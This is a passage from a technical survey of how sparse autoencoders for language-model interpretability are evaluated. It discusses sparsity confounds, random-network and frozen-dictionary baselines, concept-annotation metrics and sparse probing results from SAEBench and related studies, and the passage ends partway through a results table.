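L0 can affect scores in much the same way as width, since halving L0 and doubling the width both halve the average firing frequency. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a lower L0 often makes latents easier for people to interpret, while a higher L0 improves reconstruction and RAVEL and TPP scores, and reduces absorption. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity rises with L0. A method whose SAEs are sparser may therefore look better on autointerp and worse on absorption, even if the method itself makes no difference.

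Chanin and colleagues found that at low L0, the first-letter latents tend to have high precision but low recall, so they rarely fire on the wrong tokens but miss many of the right ones. At high L0 the reverse is true. F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and Chanin and colleagues caution against treating any L0 as optimal.

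Karvonen and colleagues advise training several SAEs with each method, at L0 values from 20 to 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. This shows whether one method leads at every level of sparsity or was only tested at a favourable L0. For a single compromise across metrics, they suggest an L0 between 50 and 150. One value is not enough, though, because the methods' relative performance in their tests varied with L0. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures at an L0 between 40 and 200, but often lost that advantage above 200. ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best on sparse probing with one latent.

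Averaging over a range of L0 values does not fully solve the problem, because SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty often miss their target L0. The values within the range can therefore differ between architectures. Karvonen and colleagues say for this reason that their averages by width are meant to show scaling trends and should not be used to compare architectures.

The comparison behind the fuzzing gap on Gemma 2 9B has a similar weakness. Paulo and colleagues list the L0 of their residual-stream SAEs for each of the model's 42 layers. The average is 39 for the smaller dictionaries and 43 for the larger ones. But at layer 1 the smaller dictionary has an L0 of 69 and the larger one 33, while at layer 32 the values are 34 and 51. Any comparison at a single layer could therefore reflect sparsity as well as width.

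Researchers can also match SAEs by how well they preserve the model's predictions, and this choice can change the result. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained to preserve the model's later computation. It found no difference in autointerp scores when the two kinds had similar L0, but the second kind scored higher in two of the three layers tested when both increased prediction loss by a similar amount.

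Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things. Matching L0 shows which method gives clearer latents when a person has the same number to read per token. If the dictionaries are matched on loss instead, the comparison shows which gives clearer latents when both preserve the model's behaviour equally well. A wide SAE usually reconstructs better at a given L0, so matching on loss would pair it with a less sparse small SAE. The wide SAE's latents would then be even rarer relative to the small SAE's, which could increase its lead on autointerp.

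### Whether larger dictionaries really have clearer latents

The rise in autointerp scores could also be genuine. Zhang and Wang point out that a dictionary with fewer latents than the layer has concepts must either leave some concepts out or combine several in one latent. Adding latents can then separate concepts that had been mixed. Once there are more latents than concepts, the extra ones can only stay unused or duplicate others. Nobody knows how many concepts a layer of a language model represents, but if current dictionaries are too small, wider ones should have clearer latents. Loss recovered also rises with width, so the higher scores of large dictionaries do not come from leaving more of the activation unexplained.

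Some evidence suggests that scores do not depend only on dictionary size. Cunningham and colleagues found high simulation scores even for dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation had dimensions, so a high score does not require narrow latents in a huge dictionary. It does not always require learning either, since some random dictionaries also score well.

The mean could also rise without any improvement in the latents that matter most. Zhang and Wang ranked latents by their average share of the total activation and tested whether a judge could correctly order three texts by activation. The judge succeeded 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. If a larger dictionary adds mostly minor latents, they could raise an unweighted mean while the dominant latents stay as unclear as before.

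Comparing only latents that fire equally often would remove the advantage rare latents have, but it could hide a real improvement. Suppose a larger dictionary splits a confusing latent into three clear, rarer ones. A frequency-matched comparison would compare those three with latents that were already rare in the small dictionary, rather than with the confusing latent they replaced.

A better test would match each latent from the small dictionary with the latents in the large one that fire on the same texts. For each of these narrower latents, the test texts on which it is silent would be ones where its siblings fire, rather than random text. A judge could pass this test for lowercase and uppercase "L" because the two explanations differ meaningfully, but would fail if the explanations of several siblings all amounted to "colour words". The evaluator would also check whether the siblings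 together fire everywhere the original latent did, and on new texts of the same kind, to find gaps like the one at "short".

The larger dictionary's latents would really be clearer if it still scored higher at equal L0 after both dictionaries had been trained until their scores stopped improving. But if its lead disappeared when sibling texts replaced random ones, the higher score would have come from how easily a judge can tell a rare latent's texts from random text. Karvonen and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues both compared widths using random texts on which the latent was silent, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

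## Scores of random networks and random dictionaries

A comparison of decomposition methods assumes that scores are high because the network learned some concepts during training and the method learned to separate them. A random baseline tests this assumption by replacing either the trained network or the learned dictionary with a random one and repeating the evaluation. If the score barely changes, it is not evidence about the part that was replaced.

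Researchers can randomise either the network or the dictionary. Scoring an SAE trained on a random network shows how much of the score depends on what the network learned. Scoring a dictionary with random parts on a trained network shows how much depends on what the SAE learned. A score could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

Clearly outscoring a random SAE is a minimal test for a trained one. It shows that training improves the score, but the trained SAE may still split, merge or miss the features that the network uses.

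A score that fails this test can still be useful. Suppose method A scores 0.90 and its random version 0.87, while method B scores 0.86 and its random version 0.80. Someone who only wants units that are easy to describe should choose A. But learning adds 0.06 to B's score and only 0.03 to A's, so A's higher score is poor evidence that A found more of what the network learned. Supporting that claim requires a separate baseline for each method.

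### Latents from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained network with four altered versions:

- A network with every weight matrix, including the token embeddings, replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the original.
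- The same, but with the trained embeddings kept.
- The network as it was at step 0, before any training.
- A control that keeps the trained weights but replaces each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurs.

Llama 3.1 70B explained and judged 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. On the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained network and the three randomised ones overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection gave similar results. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in small models such as Pythia 70M.

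With 100 latents per SAE, this test could miss a small difference. If scores vary between latents as much as in the earlier fuzzing results for Gemma 2 9B, two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.04 for the test to distinguish the gap from sampling error. Many published gaps between methods are smaller than that, so the overlap does not prove that the scores are equal. But it shows that an untrained network achieves most of the trained network's score above chance.

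Heap and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the dictionary size and k on Pythia 160M, and when they trained some SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million. They also trained a deliberately small SAE on Pythia 1B, with only twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions and four active per token. Its reconstruction was clearly worse than that of the standard SAEs, but its autointerp scores were similar.

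### Latents that fire on a single token

Many latents from randomised networks respond to a single token. One latent in Pythia 6.9B at step 0 fired on "Fest" in the names of music and comic-book festivals. Another, from a fully randomised network, fired on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Although this second latent is very simple, the explainer wrongly described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

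To measure this tendency, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "Fest" has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activity equally between two tokens has an entropy of 1, and one that divides it equally among eight has an entropy of 3.

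This measure separates trained networks from randomised ones, which fuzzing does not. In trained networks, entropy rises from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised networks it tends to stay low. The noise control has high entropy throughout, so high entropy is a sign of quality only when it comes with a good explanation. On Pythia 6.9B, only the trained network had latents that fired on many different tokens and also had high fuzzing scores. In the randomised networks, explanations tended to score worse for latents that fired on a wider range of tokens.

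In 2023, Bricken and colleagues made a similar comparison on their one-layer model, which they randomised by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. Heap and colleagues cite this as a case in which autointerp scores distinguished the two networks, but the original results are more mixed. The median score for predicting activations was higher for the random network. Its latents fell into two groups. Single-token latents were more numerous than in the trained network and easier to predict. The rest scored about as badly as the network's neurons, and well below the trained network's non-single-token latents.

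The trained network had a clear advantage on two other tests. In the first, a human rater who did not know where the latents came from preferred those from the trained network. In the second, a language model used each explanation to distinguish next tokens that the latent made more likely from random tokens. Median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network and 0.50, or chance, for the random one. Shuffling breaks any link between what makes a latent fire and what it makes the network write, so a random network can't do well on this test. The human rater also gave credit for sensible effects on the output, which explains part of the rater's preference for the trained network.

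A simple calculation shows how equal averages can hide a large difference:

| Network | Share of latents that fire on one token | Their score | Score of the other latents | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.795 |
| Trained | 30% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.795 |

The two means are identical, although the trained network's more complex latents are far easier to explain.

Two methods applied to one network can also differ in how many single-token latents they produce, as the SAE and the transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues rated did. The method with more of them then has an advantage in mean score. Reporting the scores of single-token latents separately would show how much of a method's lead comes from them.

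### Sparse structure that survives random weights

One reply to these results is that the SAEs are working correctly. Text is sparse, since any particular word is absent from most positions, and a random network may preserve this sparsity. A latent for "Fest" would then accurately describe the random network's activations.

The argument is easiest to see for a single linear layer. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few feature directions, the columns of a matrix D, with strengths z that are mostly zero and a little noise ε. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

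$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions change from D to WD, but the same features are active with the same strengths. An SAE can therefore be used to look for the same units in the output as in the input.

Real layers are not linear, so Heap and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time. They passed the data through a small random MLP and trained SAEs on its inputs and outputs, then did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance. The sparse data were much easier than the noise to reconstruct from a few latents before the MLP, but the difference was small after it because the noise had become easier to reconstruct. Word embeddings also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random MLP. Random layers may therefore create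 some apparent sparsity as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in full-sized networks.

Sparsity alone would not produce high fuzzing scores, because the latent's activity must also follow something the judge can see in the text. A latent in a randomised network can still follow a token such as "Fest", because every occurrence of that token starts with the same embedding. The control removes this consistency.

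The reply is convincing as a defence of SAEs, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks. But it also supports the criticism of the scores. If a simple property of the text is enough for a high mean score, a high mean does not show that a method has found anything the network computes. The outcome may also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, are not necessarily rare in the way many word meanings are.

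### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. (Three of them also wrote the study of sparse transformers discussed earlier.) They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction is random and stays fixed while the encoder trains.
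- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each latent fires are random and fixed. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

The SAEs in the main experiments had 73,728 latents and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 500 million tokens. For the autointerp score, GPT-4o mini wrote explanations for 200 random latents from each SAE. For each latent, it then classified 50 texts that activated the latent and 50 that did not.

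Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The three baseline scores do not all come from the same baseline. The next table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | Causal editing |
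|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on both probing and editing. The probing result of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which is much worse than the trained SAE at editing. The editing result of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is worse at probing.

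The word "match" is also too strong for the probing result. With k = 1, the trained SAE leads the frozen decoder by 0.029, but the 95% interval, based on three runs of each, is about −0.03 to 0.08. That is consistent with no difference or a substantial one. With k = 5, the lead is 0.052.

Korznikov and colleagues tested 30 pairs of SAEs, one trained and one frozen, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 pairs, on probing with k = 1 in 21, and on editing in 20. The other 19 probing and editing comparisons showed no significant difference. Some pairs used a weaker method of choosing the random starting directions, so the counts somewhat favour the trained SAEs.

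Even so, the baselines score close to the trained SAE in probing. The frozen decoder achieves 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance (0.5), and the frozen encoder achieves 62%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute part of this to dictionary size, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

### How random the baselines are

What these results say about SAEs depends on how much each baseline can still learn.

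Freezing the decoder still lets the entire encoder train, and autointerp and sparse probing depend only on the encoder. A high score on either therefore comes from the trained part of the SAE. Like Chanin's test with shuffled decoder directions, the frozen-decoder baseline confirms that these two scores do not depend on whether a latent's decoder direction is correct, but it does not show that random units are interpretable.

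The frozen decoder's directions also depend partly on the data, because the version in the table above draws them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. With directions drawn uniformly, explained variance falls from 0.570 to 0.430 and probing with k = 1 falls from 0.692 to 0.669.

The soft-frozen decoder has even more freedom. A direction d that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction $d_0$ can be written as

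$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where u is any direction perpendicular to $d_0$. The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so d has length 1. Each latent can thus reach a cosine of 0.6 with a new direction of its choice. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the constraint rules out learning real features, because they calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation is correct for exact alignment, but a latent can be useful without aligning exactly. Among 73,728 random starting directions, the closest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Moving that direction as far towards the feature as the constraint allows would raise the cosine to about 0.67, within the range of average similarities that ordinary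 SAEs reached in Chanin's synthetic tests.

Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the constraint to 0.9 and 0.95. A frozen decoder with uniformly drawn directions is the limiting case of 1, so their results form a series from full freedom to none:

| Minimum cosine with starting direction | Largest cosine with a perpendicular direction | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
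| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

They describe probing and editing scores as largely stable from 0.80 to 0.95. But with the last row included, editing scores decline as the directions become less free to move, and drop sharply once the directions cannot move at all. Probing scores show no such trend, as expected, since probing does not use the decoder.

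An edit that does nothing has a RAVEL score of about 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact but leaves all the others alone. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above this baseline, and the frozen decoder in the last row only 0.06 above it. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, the trained SAEs score just 0.51 to 0.53, and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. No SAE edits facts much better than doing nothing in these cases, so the similar scores are weak evidence about whether learned directions matter.

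The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for autointerp because it randomises when latents fire, which is what the score measures. It does clearly worse than the fully trained BatchTopK SAE. About 30% of its latents score above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averages 0.90. The soft-frozen decoder, which has a trained encoder, averages 0.88. Training the encoder therefore raises the autointerp score considerably.

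Even so, almost a third of randomly chosen firing patterns can be explained that well. These latents respond to random directions in a trained network's activations, and those activations contain plenty of learned information. Each latent also fires on only about 0.2% of tokens on average, so it may pick out just the few kinds of text that lie furthest along its direction. Korznikov and colleagues list coherent themes among the best latents of the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs, including time expressions for future events and words for kindness. A few hand-picked, convincing latents are therefore weak support for a method.

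The experiments support the claim that good scores on autointerp and probing with one latent do not establish that an SAE has learned the right directions, and that reconstruction can be fairly good even when the directions are heavily constrained. They do not show that an SAE with random firing patterns is as interpretable as a trained one, or that fixed random directions are as good for editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs.

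They recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new architecture, repeating the runs, and comparing the gaps on each metric. They have not applied the baselines to transcoders, so it is unknown how much of the transcoders' lead in autointerp would remain if each method were compared with its own frozen version.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues also compared reconstruction with the recovery of known features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

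When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

In a second, more realistic version, the most common features occurred thousands of times as often as the rarest. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

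That percentage gives every feature equal weight, however rare it is. With the frequencies used here, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE that recovers them has captured more than 9% of the activity. The missing features still matter to anyone looking for a rare concept, such as a specific kind of dangerous request, and the explained variance doesn't show that they are missing.

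The ranking of architectures is less certain. The artificial activations have one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with about one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK again did best and Matryoshka worst, with average similarities to the true features of 0.64 and 0.31 when 20 latents were active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka SAEs best on the same benchmark. The two groups measured recovery slightly differently, but a reversal this large suggests that the training recipe matters at least as much as the architecture. On real activations, TopK's advantage disappeared, and its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one. On both data sets, however, an SAE could reconstruct activations well and still have mostly wrong directions.

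### Metrics that tell trained SAEs from untrained ones

Some metrics do pass a test with random baselines. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, June 2026) studies the image models CLIP and DINOv2, where human labels can replace written explanations. It uses photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and of everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

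Their matching score measures how well latents detect labelled images. For each label, a search selects up to three latents, and the label counts as detected in an image if any of them is active. The score is the F1 of these detections, averaged over labels. Suppose ten images show striped bellies, one latent is active on five of them, and a second is active on another four plus one unrelated image. The first latent alone has an F1 of 0.67, but the pair has an F1 of 0.9. Combining latents therefore avoids penalising a dictionary merely because it splits a concept between them.

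A match could still come from something that tends to accompany the label, such as a typical background. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled property. In one pair, a bird's solid breast becomes spotted while its pose and surroundings stay the same. Their perturbation score is

$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

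where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the latents for the added property are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed property. If the "spotted" latents switch on in a net 60% of pairs and the "solid" latents switch off in a net 50%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. Latents that respond only to the background would score close to zero.

They compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with purely random activations, using CLIP, and added three metrics from earlier work:

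| Metric | What it measures | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Agreement between latents and human labels | Clearly lower for untrained and random |
| TAPAScore | Response to a change in one property | Close to zero for untrained and random |
| FMS | How well a classifier can relate latents to labels | Separates them on scenes but not on birds |
| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Little difference on either |
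| CKNNA | Whether neighbouring inputs remain neighbours | Higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones |

Random projections tend to preserve distances, so an untrained SAE can keep neighbours together without separating any concepts. This makes the CKNNA result less surprising, and it means the metric was a poor stand-in for interpretability. MS was designed for single latents, but Klotz and colleagues averaged it over the dictionary, so its failure applies only to that use.

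Their untrained SAE is easier to beat than the baselines of Korznikov and colleagues, because neither its encoder nor its decoder is trained. The matching score depends only on when latents fire, so an SAE with a trained encoder and a frozen decoder might also do well on it. The study includes no language models and no autointerp score, so it doesn't show which text metrics would pass.

One of its corrections would apply directly to language models. The untrained SAE's matching score rose with dictionary size because a larger dictionary offers more chances of an accidental match, so Klotz and colleagues subtract an untrained SAE's score before comparing sizes. After this correction, the matching score of TopK SAEs on the bird images still rose up to 2,048 latents, but their TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Both metrics reliably distinguish trained SAEs from untrained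 ones, but which trained SAE scores best depends on the metric.

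## Sparse probing as a comparison of methods

Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can detect a known concept, also relies on human labels. The result depends heavily on which concepts the evaluator chooses and how many latents the classifier may use.

### How the test works

The evaluator first divides the labelled texts into training and test sets and records one value per latent for each text, usually its average over the tokens or its activation on the last token. If $z_{ji}$ is the value of latent i on text j, and $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the training texts with and without the concept, the evaluator then ranks the latents by

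$$d_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1} z_{ji} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0} z_{ji}\right|$$

The k highest-ranked latents go into a classifier, usually logistic regression, and the score is its accuracy on the test texts.

Ranking avoids a search through the roughly $10^{22}$ possible sets of five latents in a dictionary of 65,536, but the formula ignores how noisy each latent is. Suppose latent A averages 10 on texts with the concept and 7 on the others, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, while latent B is always 1 on the first group and 0 on the second. The formula ranks A first, although a threshold on A classifies only about 56% of texts correctly and a threshold on B classifies all of them correctly. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this ranking does about as well as more complex ones, but the evidence comes from neurons rather than latents.

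The method comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models for neurons that detect any of more than 100 concepts. Using probes limited to a single neuron (k = 1), they found neurons that respond almost only to French text or to code written in Go.

Gao and colleagues adapted the test to SAEs, with 61 yes-or-no tasks. They skipped the ranking and trained a separate classifier on every latent, then kept the lowest prediction loss:

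$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\big]$$

Here y is the label, σ is the logistic function, and w and b are the classifier's weight and bias. Gao and colleagues took $z_i$ before the TopK or ReLU rule sets small values to zero, so a latent can score well on this version of the measure without ever firing on the texts. TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs, and both did much better than single coordinates (channels) of the residual stream. Scores improved during training, although SAE training did not use the labels. But they called the measure "quite noisy" and warned that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

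Comparing methods by this score assumes that a good decomposition represents each concept with only a few latents, that the model itself uses the listed concepts, and that the same k is fair to every method.

### Concepts that need more than one latent

Suppose method A has no latent for athletes in general. It has four latents, for footballers, basketball players, baseball players and hockey players, and each one fires on a quarter of the athletes and on nobody else. Method B has a single athlete latent that fires on 85% of athletes and wrongly on 5% of other people. If half the texts describe athletes, the accuracies are:

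| Latents allowed | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| k = 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| k = 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A probe that uses only one of A's latents misses three quarters of the athletes, but a probe that uses five has all four latents it needs, and the fifth does no harm. B scores higher than A at k = 1 and lower at k = 5. Both results are correct, and the choice depends on whether someone wants to identify athletes from a single latent, which favors B, or to learn which information the latents contain, which favors A.

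Low accuracy at k = 1 and high accuracy at k = 5 can have other causes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of a living female soccer player, which a model might represent as a combination of "living", "female" and "plays soccer". This decomposition would be clear, but if the other texts were spread evenly over the seven remaining combinations, the "female" latent alone would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.79, compared with 1 for all three latents together.

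The third cause is superposition, which decomposition methods are supposed to undo. The same paper describes three neurons in Pythia 1B that each respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. Their summed activity separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. So neurons that respond to many unrelated things can have the same pattern of scores as latents that are clear but narrow. Checking which units fire together helps distinguish the two cases, because only one of the four latents in method A fires on any given athlete, while all three neurons fire on "social security".

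No single k is therefore neutral. A low k favours methods that keep broad concepts whole over methods that split them, and raising k reduces that advantage. Reporting a curve over several values of k avoids having to choose one.

### Whether the labels describe what the latents detect

A probe can succeed without finding the concept it is meant to detect. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* explains how this depends on the negative examples. If a dataset for "politician" contains only people's names, a latent for anything political will pass the test. If the negatives are random words, a latent for any person will pass, because few random words refer to people.

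Sparse probing is especially likely to miss other kinds of text that a neuron fires on when those kinds are rare. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which rarely appear in a random sample of other text. Averaging activations over a text causes a similar problem, since a latent that fires only on French nouns will detect French documents just as well as one that fires on all French words.

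The datasets may also contain accidental cues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the single best latent on each of 113 tasks. The same latent was best on three tasks about different news topics, with an AUC (the chance that a classifier rates a random positive text above a random negative one) of about 0.99. They concluded that it was responding to the length of the text rather than the topic. A comparison that included these tasks would reward a method for having a length latent.

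Even a correct label doesn't show that the model uses the concept. One way to check is to switch the unit off. Setting one French neuron to zero raised prediction loss on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Neurons that pass the same probing test can therefore differ greatly in how much they affect the model's output.

### What SAEBench found

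Karvonen and colleagues drew SAEBench's 35 tasks from short biographies, Amazon reviews, European Parliament proceedings, computer code and news articles. Each task had 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens, and each latent's value was averaged over the text. With k = 1, the tasks use at most 35 latents, or 0.05% of a dictionary of 65,536. The score is therefore weak evidence of how clear the remaining latents are, whereas SAEBench's autointerp score is based on a sample of 1,000 latents.

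The scores differed little across designs, widths and levels of sparsity. ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 scored highest when the probe used one latent, although the ReLU design reconstructed activations worst and did worse than every other design on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

One possible reason is that a dense SAE has less absorption, so a general latent misses fewer texts, and the classifier can correct for the extra activity with a higher threshold. The best single-latent detectors came from dictionaries that would be hard to read, because hundreds of latents are active on every token.

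The benchmark also reports results for probing single channels of the residual stream, without a learned decomposition. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this gave an accuracy of 0.65, well below every SAE. Single channels are a weak baseline because, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out, nothing in the design of a transformer encourages features to line up with the residual stream's individual coordinates. Principal components are a stronger baseline, and the SAEs' lead over them grew substantially as k rose from 1 to 5. Reporting only k = 1 would therefore understate the SAEs' advantage.

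Sparse probing did distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 1B before and after the model was trained. The SAEs from the trained network scored significantly higher, while those from the untrained network did about as well as, or worse than, single residual-stream channels. Some of this difference comes from the networks rather than the SAEs, because an ordinary classifier given the whole activation reached 94% on the trained network and 84% on the untrained one. The 84% also suggests that many of the tasks can be solved with little more than the words in the text.

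### How much a large pool of latents helps

A dictionary with more latents gives the evaluator more candidates to choose from, which can raise the score for reasons unrelated to learning.

The first advantage is lucky selection. Suppose 65,536 independent latents have no relation to the concept, and their values follow a bell curve. With 100 training texts, half of them positive, the best latent would classify about 67% of those texts correctly by chance. It would classify only 50% of new texts correctly, so the held-out test removes this advantage completely. With 4,000 training texts, as in SAEBench, its training accuracy would be only about 53%.

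The second is chance alignment, which the held-out test does not remove. Among many random directions, some really do point partly towards the concept, and they will continue to do so on new texts. In n dimensions, the best cosine similarity among M random directions is roughly

$$c_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{n}}$$

For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the formula gives an expected best cosine of 0.085 with 4,096 random directions and 0.098 with 65,536. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact distribution of the squared cosine of two random directions, which is a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 1)/2. The exact expected values are slightly lower, at about 0.079 and 0.093, so using sixteen times as many directions raises the expected best cosine by only about 0.014.

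The effect on accuracy is even smaller. Suppose the activations vary equally in all directions, and texts with and without the concept are, on average, four standard deviations apart along the concept's own direction. A classifier that uses that direction is right 98% of the time. One that uses the best of 4,096 random directions is right 56% of the time, and one that uses the best of 65,536 is right 57% of the time.

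Random units do better than that on real activations. The frozen encoder, one of the random baselines Chanin cites in criticising SAE benchmarks, scored 0.638 with 73,728 latents. On the same layer, the 2,304 channels of the residual stream scored 0.65 with 32 times fewer candidates. If the number of candidates were the main reason for these scores, the channels should have done worse.

The better explanation is that real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If nearly all the variation lay in 100 directions, the best of 4,096 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.37 with a concept in the space they span, and the accuracy in the example would be 77%. Topic and language probably each affect many of the directions with the most variation, so an arbitrary unit partly reflects both.

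Even a small set of arbitrary units can score 0.65, so comparing dictionaries of equal width is not enough to correct for chance. Each method also needs its own random baseline.

### Probes that use the whole activation

Sparse probing compares decompositions with one another. Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether someone who needs a detector should use an SAE at all, rather than a classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

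Their 113 tasks are the ones SAEBench later added as sae-probes, which Chanin rates as its most reliable measure. They range from whether an athlete plays basketball to whether one sentence implies another. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and the activation on the last token of each text. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the top 16 or 128 latents of dictionaries with 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the full activation:

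- logistic regression
- logistic regression on principal components
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

A comparison that tried dozens of SAE probes and reported the best test result would favour SAEs. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data, first from the baselines B alone and then from the baselines together with the SAE probes S. They then compared the test results of the two choices:

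$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{B\cup S} - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{B}$$

Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The procedure selects the SAE probe for its higher validation score, so Δ is 0.87 − 0.89 = −0.02. Adding an option can therefore lower the test score, and someone who has to choose a detector before seeing how it performs faces the same risk.

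With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because plenty of clean data leaves little room for improvement. They had hoped that SAEs would help in four harder conditions, in which a classifier might benefit from starting with meaningful units:

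| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Quiver of arrows | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Against logistic regression | Worse on average |
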